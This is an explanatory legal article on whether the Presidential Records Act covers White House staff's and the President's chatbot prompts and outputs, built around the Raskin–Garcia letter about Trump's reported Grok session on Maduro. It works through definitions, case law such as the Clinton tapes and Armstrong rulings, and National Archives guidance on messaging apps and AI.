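# The Presidential Records Act and White House chatbot prompts in the Raskin–Garcia letter on Grok

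## The letter, the reported Grok session and the law the letter invokes

The Presidential Records Act (the Act), a 1978 United States law, makes the official records of a presidency public property and requires their preservation. On 28 October 2026, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, wrote to President Donald Trump that the Act covers conversations with AI chatbots. They were responding to a magazine report that Trump had spent hours in the Oval Office asking questions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, including one about capturing Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. American forces seized Maduro a few weeks after the session.

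Raskin wrote as ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the House Judiciary Committee, and Garcia as ranking member of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The letter is dated Wednesday 28 October, and a House Oversight Democrats press release, *Ranking Members … Demand White House Preserve Trump's AI Chatbot Conversations* (2026), announced it on Thursday 29 October. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the letter was sent to Trump that Thursday, while Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, says it was unveiled on 30 October.

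### Whom and what the claim covers

In the letter posted by House Judiciary Democrats (2026), Raskin and Garcia first ask whether Trump has "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok to carry out his official duties. If so, they write, the prompts (what a user submits to a chatbot) and outputs (what the chatbot returns) are the "sole property of the United States" and the law requires their preservation. Their claim extends beyond Trump's use of Grok to all White House staff and every chatbot on the market.

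The claim covers the President and his staff and advisers in the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of offices that serves the President directly and includes the White House Office and the National Security Council. Cabinet departments such as Defense and State are outside the EOP. The letter names Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity as examples, so the claim also applies to other chatbots. Raskin and Garcia say the government owns the prompts that these people submit in carrying out the President's "constitutional, statutory, or other official or ceremonial duties". Their claim does not extend to personal uses, such as an aide asking ChatGPT for a recipe to cook at home.

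The letter states categorically that official exchanges with chatbots fall under the Act, and it makes no claim about private ones. Summaries of the letter have blurred this position. One sentence in the release from House Oversight Democrats describes the prompts of the President and his staff, and the responses, as presidential records without mentioning official work. Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) understates the claim, reporting only that the lawmakers argue official exchanges "could fall" under the Act.

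A footnote supports the claim with two provisions of title 44 of the United States Code. Under section 2201(2), presidential records are documentary materials, or separable parts of them, that certain people create or receive: the President, his immediate staff, and any other EOP office or employee "whose function is to advise or assist the President". The definition covers only materials created or received in the course of activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" the President's official or ceremonial duties. Section 2202 reserves to the United States "complete ownership, possession, and control" of presidential records. The United States therefore owns chatbot exchanges about official work if they meet the definition, but showing that they do is the hard part of the argument.

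The letter's wording differs slightly from the statute's. The statute's phrase "relate to or have an effect upon" is broader than the letter's "in carrying out", so the statute may well cover a question that a President asks out of mere curiosity about an operation he is considering. The statute is narrower about people, since it refers to "immediate staff" where Raskin and Garcia write "your staff". Their quotation also ends before the Act's exclusion for personal records, which matters for some of what Trump reportedly asked.

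The footnote also does not cite section 2203(a), which imposes the duty to preserve. *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, explains that the Act obliges a President to "take all such steps as may be necessary" to document official activities, deliberations, decisions and policies adequately and to keep the resulting records. The omission does not weaken the claim, since the duty is still in the Act, but a reader who looks up only the two cited sections will find the rule on ownership and not the instruction to preserve.

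### What one official says happened in December 2025

The account of the session comes from *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME profile of the President published on 1 October (Cortellessa, 2026). The meeting between Trump and Musk had not been public knowledge before. Cortellessa later described the source as an official who was present, whom TIME has not named.

According to the official, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. At the time, the military was carrying out lethal strikes on Venezuelan boats that Trump alleged were smuggling drugs. In the version House Judiciary Democrats quote, Grok answered that Maduro was a "deeply unpopular dictator" and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. Celebrations followed, and Trump,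 "according to officials", "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

That last detail comes from more than one official, but the question and the answer come from one person. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), a secondary summary, notes that TIME's report included no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. Later coverage adds little corroboration. Raskin and Garcia cite the technology site TechCrunch for Grok's answer, but TechCrunch was summarizing TIME, and Kimmins (2026), in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*, also retells the TIME account. An eyewitness is good evidence that the session took place, but weaker evidence for the exact words of an exchange that happened about ten months before publication, in a conversation that lasted hours.

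The retellings also differ in how they describe the celebrations. The letter says that exiled Venezuelans in the United States celebrated, whereas Bot Mutiny, citing TIME, reports only that celebrations broke out in the streets. The difference matters for judging whether Grok's forecast, which was about Venezuelans in general, came true, but it doesn't affect the records question.

The difference between a forecast and advice matters more. As the official tells it, Trump asked Grok to predict a reaction, and nobody has reported that he asked whether to go ahead. Raskin and Garcia call this seeking "advice on carrying out some of your presidential duties", and Kimmins goes further, describing reporting that suggested the sessions inspired the operation. An Agence France-Presse dispatch, The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), more carefully reports that no evidence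 has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. That caution is right, but it does not answer the legal claim, because the definition in section 2201(2) depends on whether the activity related to the President's duties. A President who asks a chatbot about a possible military operation may create a record even if he ignores the reply.

The questions about legacy may be private, since a President may wonder about his place in history for reasons unrelated to running the government. The Act leaves purely private material to him. One long conversation could include both official and private questions.

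### What nobody has established

Very little is public about how the session worked, and most of the gaps matter for preservation.

Nobody has reported whose device Trump used or whose account was open. The device could have been his own phone, Musk's, an aide's, or a government computer. If the account was a consumer login belonging to Trump or Musk, the conversation took place on a non-official account, which the government does not run or archive, and the account holder or xAI may have any copy. Kimmins notes that the Pentagon signed a deal to use Grok in July 2025, so a government route to it existed by then, but no report connects that deal to the Oval Office session.

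It is also unclear whether Trump typed the questions, spoke them, or had somebody else enter them. The letter describes him as "talking to" Grok and the TIME account says he was "asking" it questions, but either verb could fit all three possibilities. Typed questions normally leave a written conversation, while spoken ones may leave a transcript, an audio file, both or neither, depending on the product and its settings.

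No one has said publicly that a record of the session survives, that anyone deleted it, or that anyone in the White House has looked for it. The session lasted several hours, but the public accounts include only one question and a summary of one answer. They don't give the exact date in December or list who was in the room besides Trump, Musk and the official who later spoke to TIME.

### What Raskin and Garcia ask for

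Many of these gaps would close if the White House gave Raskin and Garcia what they want. They call on Trump to preserve the prompts and outputs, and they ask for a closed-door briefing from a White House representative by 5 p.m. on 11 November. The call for preservation is in substance a notice: on their reading the duty already exists, and the letter removes any excuse that nobody had thought of chatbots. The briefing is a new request. Wilkinson gives the fullest list of what it should cover, and Tech Times UK and The Korea Times fill in some items:

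- Trump's own use of AI chatbots, including whether he consulted Grok in front of people from outside the government, such as Musk
- the White House's policies for retaining prompts and outputs, and the systems it uses to detect staff who do not comply
- its agreements with chatbot vendors, and whether those companies may train their models on what the government enters
- restrictions on submitting classified information
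- cybersecurity safeguards, and any access that vendors or other third parties have to the conversations
- past incidents with chatbots that raised concerns

A social media post that Tech Times UK reproduces counts ten demands, so the letter divides the ground more finely than this list does.

The item on vendors is the most likely to show whether logs exist. A contract between the White House and a chatbot company would normally specify who stores the conversations and for how long. If there is no contract and Trump or his staff have been using consumer apps, the terms of those apps govern the company's copy of the conversations. The item on retention policies would show whether anyone had told staff before October 2026 that a chatbot exchange might be a record.

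Neither Wilkinson nor The Korea Times reports a demand for copies of the chats. Wilkinson writes that Raskin and Garcia want the briefing by that date so that their committees have time for legislative and remedial action. Most of the letter's roughly three pages of argument concern why the chats matter: Congress's war powers, the security of the information that officials type into a chatbot, and the influence of the people who design it. The duty to preserve does not depend on these policy reasons.

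### The law in outline

For most of American history, Presidents owned their papers and took them home when they left office. A 1955 law allowed the government to accept presidential papers for a library but didn't require Presidents to offer any. This arrangement broke down with Richard Nixon, who had secretly taped hundreds of conversations in the Oval Office. Soon after resigning in 1974, he reached an agreement with the Administrator of General Services, whose agency then ran the National Archives. The tapes and more than 40 million pages of records would go to California in Nixon's custody. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreement explicitly allowed the eventual destruction of the tapes.

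Congress stopped it with the Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act of 1974, which directed the Administrator of General Services to take possession of Nixon's records. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977 in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*. The law applied only to Nixon. A federal appeals court later held that the papers had been his property when Congress acted and that the government owed compensation for them. In 2000 the Justice Department agreed to pay his estate $18 million.

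Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the records of Presidents from Ronald Reagan onward belong to the United States from the moment somebody creates or receives them. This is why Raskin and Garcia can speak of property. If the Act covers the Grok session, Trump never owned the record of it, so he has no ownership to hand over and the government has nothing to buy.

The Act classifies documentary material, its broad term for recorded information in any form, by its connection with the President's work. Material that meets the definition in section 2201(2) is a presidential record. The President keeps personal records, which are of a "purely private or nonpublic character" and unrelated to the President's duties. Diaries and private political papers are the usual examples.

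Congress amended the Act in 2014 to make explicit that documentary material includes recordings in digital form. The amendments also added section 2209, which requires a President, Vice President or covered employee who sends an official message from a non-official account to copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. Congress had private email in mind. It is harder to say whether a chatbot conversation counts as such a message than whether it counts as documentary material.

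A sitting President has sole responsibility for the custody of presidential records and access to them, and may destroy them only in narrow circumstances. When the term ends, the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives and Records Administration (National Archives), becomes responsible for preserving the records and eventually opening them. The public must wait at least five years after the presidency ends, and a President may restrict certain categories for up to twelve. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a log of the December 2025 session would open in January 2034 at the earliest. Even then, either Trump or the President in office could claim a constitutional privilege against its release. Raskin and Garcia wrote to the White House and not to the Archivist because the White House must preserve the records until January 2029.

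A separate law, the Federal Records Act of 1950, governs the records of federal agencies such as the Pentagon and has never applied to presidential records. Within the EOP, the National Security Council's staff create presidential records, but the Office of Management and Budget counts as an agency. The same prompt to the same chatbot can therefore fall under different laws depending on who typed it.

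Besides the Grok session, Raskin and Garcia cite a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, whose author had relied on a chatbot, and a strike on an Iranian school that reporting linked to the military's overreliance on AI. In both cases, the military was using the AI system. Unless the material reached the President or the White House staff who advise him, its preservation falls under the Federal Records Act, which the letter's footnote does not invoke. As Wilkinson summarizes the National Archives' position, agencies should keep AI use and results as records when they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business, though each agency judges for itself when its reliance reaches that point.

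All of this assumes that the Act binds the President. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the whole Act is unconstitutional and that Trump need not comply with it. The executive branch customarily treats OLC opinions as binding, but they do not bind the courts or Congress. Raskin and Garcia wrote to Trump nearly seven months later on the assumption that the Act is still law.

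## Deciding whether a chatbot exchange is a presidential record

If the Act still applies, the claim depends on the definition of a presidential record in section 2201, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). Congress wrote that definition in 1978 and last amended it in 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To be a presidential record, an item must be documentary material that a covered person created or received in the course of activities connected with the President's duties, and no exclusion can apply. A prompt and its output are separate items, and one can qualify when the other does not.

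### Documentary material

Section 2201(1) lists books, correspondence, memoranda, photographs, maps and films, and ends with electronic or mechanical "recordations, whether in analog, digital, or any other form". A typed prompt and the chatbot's output in a saved chat history are both digital recordations. The 1978 text already included electronic recordations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Presidential Records Act* (2026) explains that, since the 2014 amendment, whether the White House must preserve information has depended on its content rather than its medium.

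White House Counsel David Warrington takes the same view of the medium, although he rejects the Act. He told EOP staff that "the medium of the material does not matter" and that they should save material related to their duties (Warrington 2026, *Records Retention Policy After Office of Legal Counsel Finding*). He wrote the memo on 2 April, the day after the OLC opinion. He does not mention AI, but nothing in his general rule would exempt a saved chat.

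Spoken exchanges are harder to classify because a recordation exists only if something recorded the words. If Trump spoke to Grok, Grok answered aloud, and neither the device nor xAI kept any audio or text, there would be no documentary material for the United States to own, even if the whole conversation was about a military operation. A transcript or audio file would be documentary material, even if the app saved it automatically without anyone in the room knowing, because the definition does not require that anyone meant to make a record.

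The duty in section 2203(a) to adequately document the President's deliberations and decisions might still apply to an unrecorded conversation. On a strict reading, someone should have written a note of any spoken exchange that informed a decision. Warrington goes further, complaining that the Act's text "certainly suggests" that staff must transcribe phone calls, meetings and informal discussions, which he says no administration ever required. He probably overstates the duty, because a short memo can adequately document a deliberation. But if he is right about past practice, it would be hard to argue that a President who talks to a chatbot must have the whole conversation transcribed.

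### Created or received

Section 2201(2) of the Act applies to material "created or received" by the people it covers, who include the President's staff. An aide who types a prompt creates it. The output is generated by software, which is not on the Act's list of covered people, but the aide receives it. A lobbyist's letter can become a presidential record when staff receive it in the course of official work, even though the lobbyist has no government role, and the same is true of a chatbot's output. Raskin and Garcia therefore do not need to establish who wrote the output.

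The harder case is a prompt that Musk typed on his own phone while Trump watched. Musk was a former adviser by December 2025, so a prompt he wrote himself would not count as created by a covered person. But if Trump told him what to ask, Trump created the prompt in the ordinary sense, as he would by dictating a letter to a secretary. Cortellessa reports that Trump asked the questions, which supports that reading regardless of whose phone it was.

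If Musk thought of a question himself, the prompt probably falls outside the Act unless he sent it to Trump or an aide. Whether the Act covers the output is arguable. Section 2201 does not define "received", and a visitor who holds up a page for the President to read and then pockets it has arguably shown him a document without giving him one. But the duty in section 2203(a) extends to the President's deliberations, and an answer can inform those whether he reads it on Musk's screen or his own. A forwarded chat, a screenshot or a printout would remove the doubt. Musk's ownership of the phone affects who holds the log and how the government could get it, but the definition does not depend on who owns the device.

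Drafts and discarded answers are presidential records if the work was official. The Act's definition has no exception for drafts and does not require anyone to adopt, finish or even read what they received. If an aide asks for five versions of a statement and uses one, all five are records, and so is an answer that the aide stopped reading halfway through. A question that the aide typed and deleted without sending may also count if the software saved it, but Raskin and Garcia claim only that prompts people "have submitted" are records.

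### Covered people

The Act names the President himself, so the reported session raises no difficulty on this point. EOP staff outside his immediate circle are covered if their function is to "advise or assist" him. Until 2014 the phrase was "advise and assist", so an aide who runs the President's schedule and never offers an opinion now fits more easily.

Whether a person creates presidential records depends on the office they hold at the time. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites National Archives guidance that a President-elect's transition team does not create presidential records. A policy aide's ChatGPT history from December 2024 would fall outside the Act, while the same aide's history from February 2025, after Trump took office, could fall within it. A friend who advises the President informally, without a position in the EOP, does not create presidential records either,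 but what the friend sends to the White House may become a presidential record when it is received.

### Activities that relate to official duties

Whether an exchange meets the definition depends on what the covered person was doing at the time, so the same prompt can be a presidential record in one case and not in another. An aide's exchange with a chatbot about the weather in Caracas belongs to the United States if she was preparing a military briefing, but to her if she asked because her brother was flying there on holiday.

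This makes it hard to decide how to treat exchanges in which staff use a chatbot like a search engine. An aide who looks up the population of Venezuela for a briefing paper has created and received documentary material in the course of official work, and section 2201 sets no minimum level of importance. The Act does exclude "stocks of publications", which suggests that Congress had little interest in reference material for its own sake and supports the objection that it can't have meant the White House to keep every lookup. But unlike a printed almanac, a chatbot writes its output in reply to one person, and the prompt shows what that person wanted to know.

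The better answer to the objection is that the Act lets a President discard trivial records. Under 44 U.S.C. § 2203(c), he may throw out records that have lost their value for administration, history, information or evidence, provided he first gets the Archivist's written views. A White House could use that procedure to discard lookups and rejected drafts in bulk, but it would still have to treat them as records.

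### Personal records, diaries and copies

Material counts as a personal record only if it is private or nonpublic and also unconnected with the President's duties. The second condition usually decides the question, because nearly everything a President writes is nonpublic when he writes it. A secret question about a secret operation, for example, is not a personal record, because it relates to the President's duties.

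Section 2201(3)(A) treats a diary, or personal notes that serve as one, as personal unless the President prepared or used it for "transacting Government business", or circulated or communicated it in the course of that business. Presidents' diaries are usually about the presidency, and a diary can discuss official acts throughout and still belong to the President. Some people confide in chatbots, and a President who dictated his reflections on the day to one each night would have a fair claim that the log was his diary.

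The leading ruling on this clause is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. National Archives and Records Administration* (2012). The historian Taylor Branch made 79 audiotapes with President Bill Clinton between 1993 and 2001, and Clinton kept them when he left office. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group, alleged in its complaint that the tapes captured Clinton's side of phone calls with foreign leaders and senators, his thoughts on whether to fire the director of the CIA, and decisions about military involvement in Haiti. The group wanted the National Archives to take custody of the tapes and release them.

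Judge Amy Berman Jackson accepted that the argument "has some force", since a verbatim recording of a President at work plainly relates to his work. But she wrote that under the diary clause, the tapes' status depended on Clinton's purpose in making them and how he used them, not on their contents. She asked Judicial Watch's lawyer how she could decide without knowing what Clinton had in mind, and the lawyer replied, "Well, that's the problem." Judicial Watch had not alleged that anyone besides Clinton and Branch had the tapes, or that Clinton used them in official business.

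The Clinton tapes case gives the White House a serious argument that the Grok session was personal. When the National Archives turned down Judicial Watch's request in 2010, its deputy head considered whether Clinton intended the tapes as government material, whether anyone circulated them, and whether anyone relied on them as policy documents. Like Clinton, Trump was talking in the White House with a friendly outsider, and nobody has reported that he circulated the answers or that staff relied on them.

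The comparison is weakest for the Maduro question. Jackson's test of purpose and use comes from the clause on diaries and their equivalents, and a request for a forecast about a possible military target is not much like a diary entry. Outside that clause, the main definition applies, and it covers material that a covered person created or received in the course of official activity, whether or not he used it afterward. A prompt is also better evidence of purpose than a tape of someone reminiscing, because people generally tell a chatbot what they want.

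An aide who asks a chatbot to summarize a report will often upload the report too. The Act excludes extra copies "produced only for convenience of reference" if they are clearly identified as such. An upload is hard to fit into this exclusion, since the aide made the copy for the chatbot to process and probably never labeled it. The upload, or at least a reliable pointer to the original, is also worth keeping because historians otherwise couldn't tell what a prompt like "summarize this" referred to.

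The Presidential Records Act's exclusion for an agency's official records applies to the agency's own copy of an attached CIA or Pentagon report, which stays under the Federal Records Act. The exclusion does not cover the aide's prompt or the chatbot's summary, which are new items the aide created and received while working for the President.

### Splitting one conversation

The definitions of presidential and personal records both include "any reasonably segregable portion" of documentary material, so a single document can be part presidential and part personal if someone can reasonably separate the parts. This matters a great deal for a session that lasted hours and moved between subjects, but House Judiciary Democrats quote the phrase in the letter's footnote without discussing it.

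Chat logs are easier to split than most documents because the software already divides them into prompts and outputs. Suppose a President asks about his back pain, then asks how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. He can keep the exchange about his back, but the government owns the one about Venezuela. Neither the White House nor Raskin and Garcia could use one exchange to justify withholding or claiming the whole log.

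An exchange is harder to split when it serves both official and personal purposes. If the President goes on to ask whether historians would admire him for removing Maduro, the question cannot be divided into an official part and a personal part. The Act's wording favors treating such an exchange as presidential, because a personal record must have no relation to the President's duties and this one has some. A chatbot's replies can also depend on what the user told it earlier. If the President asks, "Given my back, should I make the flight to the summit?", the question is official, but a later reader would need some of the private material to understand it.

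### Who sorts the records, and who can check

Section 2203(b) requires that, as far as practicable, documentary materials "be categorized as Presidential records or personal records upon their creation or receipt" and filed separately. It doesn't specify who decides. In the Clinton case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the Act as leaving the decision to the President, during his term and "in his sole discretion". The National Archives' *The Presidential Records Act* likewise states that the agency has no formal role in how a sitting President manages his records, except when he proposes to dispose of some.

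Jackson dismissed the case in March 2012 because she could give Judicial Watch no remedy. The National Archives did not have the tapes, had no power to reclassify them and had no duty to seize them from a former President. She did not rule that the tapes were personal. She seriously doubted that a court could review a President's decision to keep something as personal, but she left that question open.

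Precedent is mixed on whether courts can review a President's decision to classify a record as personal. In two 1990s rulings in litigation over White House computer files, a federal appeals court first refused to review a President's record-keeping decisions, then allowed review of guidelines on what counts as a presidential record. The second ruling was meant to stop Presidents from classifying agency records, which the public can request sooner, as presidential. Jackson pointed out that the appeals court never set a similar limit on what a President may call personal. But another judge on her court had written in 1995 that the second ruling did not necessarily rule out such a limit.

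Judicial Watch has since drawn a much broader lesson from its defeat than the ruling supports. After the FBI seized records from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, the group's president, Tom Fitton, told The Washington Times in *Presidential records found right in Clinton's drawer* that if Clinton had the tapes, "they are presumably personal". Jackson did not hold that a President makes an official document personal by taking it home, and most of her opinion concerns the National Archives' lack of power to do anything about the tapes.

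Fitton's reading has some basis in how Jackson handled the facts. Clinton had apparently never announced a decision about the tapes, and Jackson treated his keeping them as the decision. Nobody has reported that Trump or his staff categorized the Grok session as presidential or personal in December 2025, when the Act required it. If the log stays in a private account until January 2029, a court that followed Jackson could treat that as Trump's decision that the log was personal. This gives Raskin and Garcia a good reason to press the matter while he is still in office.

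Warrington's memo leaves less room for such a decision when staff are involved. He writes that EOP staff own none of the records they create or obtain in their work and need not keep personal documents unrelated to their duties. An aide who applied his general rule would sort most chatbot exchanges much as the Act does. But the memo is guidance for staff and gives the President no instructions about his own material.

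### Six prompts sorted

The results below assume that a written log exists and, except in the Pentagon example, that a covered person typed or dictated each prompt. The output has the same status as the prompt in every row. Only the questions about Maduro and legacy come from reporting, and the other four are hypothetical.

| Prompt | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Trump asks how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture | Presidential record | Relates to a possible military operation |
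| Trump asks about his legacy | Depends on the wording and the use | Private reflection or official business |
| A President asks about the side effects of a medicine he takes | Personal record | Purely private |
| A White House aide asks for a speech backing a candidate for Congress | Usually a personal record | Relates directly to a particular person's election |
| A National Security Council aide asks for a summary of an intelligence report | Presidential record | Advises the President as part of the job |
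| A Pentagon analyst asks about a ship's cargo | Agency record | Works for an agency outside the EOP |

Trump's question about Maduro is the clearest candidate for a presidential record among those reporters have described. He was asking about the consequences of capturing Venezuela's leader while forces under his command were already attacking Venezuelan boats. The White House might answer that Musk was showing off a product and Trump was only playing with it. That could be right, and one official's memory is weak evidence of what the two men thought they were doing. But a demonstration can become official business when a President uses it to explore a military option, and the Act's phrase "relate to" is broad enough to cover that.

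The public account doesn't give enough detail to classify the questions about legacy as presidential or personal records, because Cortellessa reports their subject but not their wording. If a President asks how historians will rank him, he is reflecting on his reputation, much as he might in a diary, and the exchange is probably personal. But if he asks which unfinished policy would most improve his standing, and then acts on the answer, he has used the chatbot for government business. The same official also described questions about Trump's presidency, which are more likely to include official matters. Someone would have to review the log exchange by exchange to classify them.

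A question about a medicine's side effects is personal even if the President asks it at the Resolute Desk during working hours, because the definition does not refer to place or time. The exchange would not be personal if he asked whether the medicine might impair his judgment during a crisis, or whether he should temporarily hand his powers to the Vice President before an operation, because both questions concern his ability to carry out his duties.

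The exchange about the campaign speech can be a personal record even though the aide draws a government salary. The Act treats material about the election of a particular person to federal, state or local office as personal if it has no relation to the President's duties and no direct effect on them. A speech that only praises the candidate meets that test. If the draft also announces a new tariff, the passage on the tariff is presidential and the White House can separate it from the rest. If the aide asks the chatbot which tariff would win the most votes in the candidate's district, the exchange is presidential because the politics cannot be separated from the policy.

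The National Security Council aide's exchange is a presidential record even if the summary never reaches the President, because the aide's function is to advise him and the work relates to the President's duties. Classified content does not change this, since section 2201 does not distinguish between classified and unclassified material. Security law separately governs whether the aide should have put such a report into a commercial chatbot.

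The Pentagon analyst's exchange is not a presidential record because the analyst works outside the Executive Office of the President, and the definition also excludes agency records. The Pentagon must handle the exchange under the Federal Records Act. If the output goes into a memo for the President, the copy that the White House receives becomes a presidential record, but the analyst's prompt stays with the Pentagon. A historian would then find the chatbot's conclusion in the presidential records and the prompt in the Pentagon's.

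### How far "any prompts" reaches

Raskin and Garcia's reading is well supported where a covered person typed an official question and the software saved the exchange. It needs no new doctrine for AI, because the Act's text covers digital material, the chatbot's output counts as material received, and none of the exclusions mentions software or automated advice. Anyone arguing that the Act does not cover such an exchange would have to show that the activity was private.

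The letter's claim about "any prompts" is sound only with the qualification that follows it, about carrying out official or ceremonial duties. Without that qualification, it would also cover the question about medicine, the pure campaign speech and perhaps most of the talk about legacy, none of which are presidential records under the Act. The letter also goes too far in telling Trump that the exchanges "legally must be preserved for posterity". The Act requires him to keep them for now but lets him dispose of worthless ones through the procedure in section 2203.

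The letter limits its claim to official duties, which makes it legally accurate but lets Trump accept the claim and still preserve nothing from the Grok session, by deciding that none of it was official. That decision would be hard to defend under section 2201 for the Maduro question. But the only people known to have been in the room are Trump, Musk and an unnamed official, and under the Clinton ruling Trump decides which records are presidential and which are personal.

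## Comparing chatbot logs with email, texts and other governments' practice

The White House faced a dispute over preserving email long before its staff used chatbots. On 19 January 1989, the last full day of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the National Security Archive, a nonprofit group separate from the National Archives, requested everything stored on the email systems of the Executive Office of the President and the National Security Council. At the same time, it sued with the researcher Scott Armstrong and others to stop the government from destroying the material. The systems dated from the mid-1980s and were available to about 1,300 federal employees, whose notes often resembled letters or memoranda.

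### Why a printout did not replace the email

The D.C. Circuit's *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993) is the most important ruling for chatbots. The court applied the Federal Records Act because the National Security Council then kept some of its files as agency records.

The government did not deny that an email could be a record. It argued that staff had instructions to print any email that qualified, and that the version left on the computer was then an extra copy. The Federal Records Act excludes "extra copies of documents preserved only for convenience of reference", so the case depended on whether the paper and electronic versions were copies of each other.

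Printed copies of emails often left out information that was in the electronic versions. When an aide sent a note to a distribution list, the printout might show only "List A" and not the names of the people on it. The system could also record when a recipient opened a note, but that time never appeared on paper. Someone reading the paper file might therefore be unable to tell which officials had known something, or when they learned it. The judges called the two versions "kissing cousins" at most, and the printouts "dismembered documents". Because the paper was incomplete, the electronic version remained a record and the agencies had to manage it as one.

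The government also argued that agencies could decide that the missing details were not "appropriate for preservation", a phrase in the Federal Records Act's definition of a record. The court allowed agencies some discretion over whether a particular document qualifies, but did not let them exclude the same part of every document, or seven years of email that nobody had surveyed. It also upheld a requirement that the agencies periodically check how staff were keeping electronic records.

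Aides can take the same shortcut with a chat log by pasting an answer into a memo, or printing the conversation, and considering the record preserved. The pasted text will usually lack the time of each prompt, the model version and any files the aide uploaded.

A chat's timestamp is closest to what the court protected in 1993. It could show whether Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react before he settled on capturing Maduro, when the forecast might have helped him decide, or afterward, when it could not have. The model version is roughly equivalent to the sender's name on an email because it identifies what produced the answer. The name "Grok" alone does not, since the letter posted by House Judiciary Democrats, in which Raskin and Garcia describe Musk's changes to Grok in 2025, says its answers changed as a result. The judges were not considering model versions in 1993, so applying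 their reasoning to them is an inference. Attachments are a simpler case because an uploaded file is part of what the aide sent, like an enclosure with a letter.

The same reasoning should apply to presidential records, because it relied on the exception for extra copies being narrow, and the Presidential Records Act's exception is narrower, covering only copies clearly identified as such. The White House would still have to keep the full log even if it had printed Grok's answer.

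*Armstrong* did not, however, require agencies to create new information for researchers, so if the software never recorded which model answered, nobody has to reconstruct it. The case also concerned computers that the government ran and backed up to tape. If Trump used a consumer account, the complete log may exist only at xAI, and the ruling offers little guidance on what the White House must do to get it.

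### Digital form and disappearing messages

Two decades later, Congress's *Presidential and Federal Records Act Amendments of 2014* (2014) added digital form to the Presidential Records Act. It also changed the Federal Records Act, defining recorded information at agencies to include information "created, manipulated, communicated, or stored in digital or electronic form", which describes a chatbot's output well.

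Under the amendments, the Archivist's decision about what counts as a federal record binds every agency. Congress gave the Archivist no such power over the President, only permission to store his electronic records for him.

The amendments' rule on copying messages from non-official accounts also fits text messages better than chatbots. It covers systems used for "communicating between individuals", and a chatbot is not an individual. The White House could therefore argue that the rule's 20-day deadline for forwarding a copy does not apply to chat logs, though the wording does not affect whether those logs are records.

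The National Archives restated the rules for text messages in 2025, after it emerged that senior officials had been using Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Marco Rubio, then acting Archivist as well as Secretary of State, had been in one of the chats. On 25 April his senior adviser at the National Archives, Jim Byron, warned agency heads in a letter that auto-delete could prevent officials from meeting their obligations and cause "the permanent loss of federal records". E Pluribus Unum's *U.S. National Archives reminds all officials* reproduces the letter.

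The National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* (2025) gave more detailed instructions a week later. Officials may use Signal or WhatsApp for government business, but a message about that business is a federal record even if it was sent from a personal account. Agencies can't assume that all such messages are trivial and set them to delete automatically. An agency may discard a message as "transitory" if, for example, it only arranges a meeting, but not if it documents how officials made or carried out a policy, or records a decision by a senior official whose messages the agency keeps permanently.

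Somebody therefore has to judge each message before deleting it, which the National Archives concedes can be "time-consuming and unfeasible". Its solution is software that captures every message automatically and lets the agency manage them by category. The same approach would work for chatbots if the software captures each conversation before the user or the vendor deletes it.

### What the National Archives tells agencies about AI

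The National Archives issued separate guidance on AI on 21 August 2026, about two months before Raskin and Garcia wrote to Trump. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) gives the guidance's starting point in its headline. The headline appears to contradict the two lawmakers because the National Archives was interpreting a different statute from the Presidential Records Act.

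The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* gives two requirements for a federal record: an agency made or received the information in connection with public business, and the agency has preserved it, or ought to preserve it, for its value as evidence or information. Most of the advice on chatbots concerns the second requirement. Agencies should ask whether anyone relied on the material in making a decision, used it in official business, circulated it or put it into an agency system.

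Prompts saved in an agency system are likely to be records if someone circulates them or uses them officially for more than personal convenience. Outputs saved there are likely to be records if someone uses them for official business. Answers that nobody acts on are probably not records, and neither is a chat history that an employee keeps only as a reminder and doesn't circulate or use to make decisions.

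In one of the National Archives' examples, an employee researching a white paper asks a chatbot preliminary questions and leaves the chat history on in case she needs it. Her assignment then changes, and she never uses the answers or shares them with anyone. The exchange is likely not a record, even though it was for work. In a second example, an agency logs everything its employees do with an AI system. Retaining the log does not by itself make it a record, but any part that security staff extract to investigate an employee becomes one.

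Under the guidance, a chatbot exchange may well be a record if an official bases a decision on the answer, even if the official read it privately. FedScoop's summary, that AI use for "personal convenience" need not follow the retention rules, is too lenient because basing a decision on an answer goes beyond personal convenience.

The most contestable passage concerns chats that stay with the vendor. The National Archives says that material an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude "passively" retains is not necessarily "received" by the agency, unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. This is hard to reconcile with the National Archives' position on Signal, where a message on a personal account was a record regardless of where it was stored. The reasoning may also be circular, because agencies are supposed to capture material that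 is a record, but here its status as a record depends partly on whether they capture it. An official who never saves a consequential answer might therefore seem to have created no record that needed saving.

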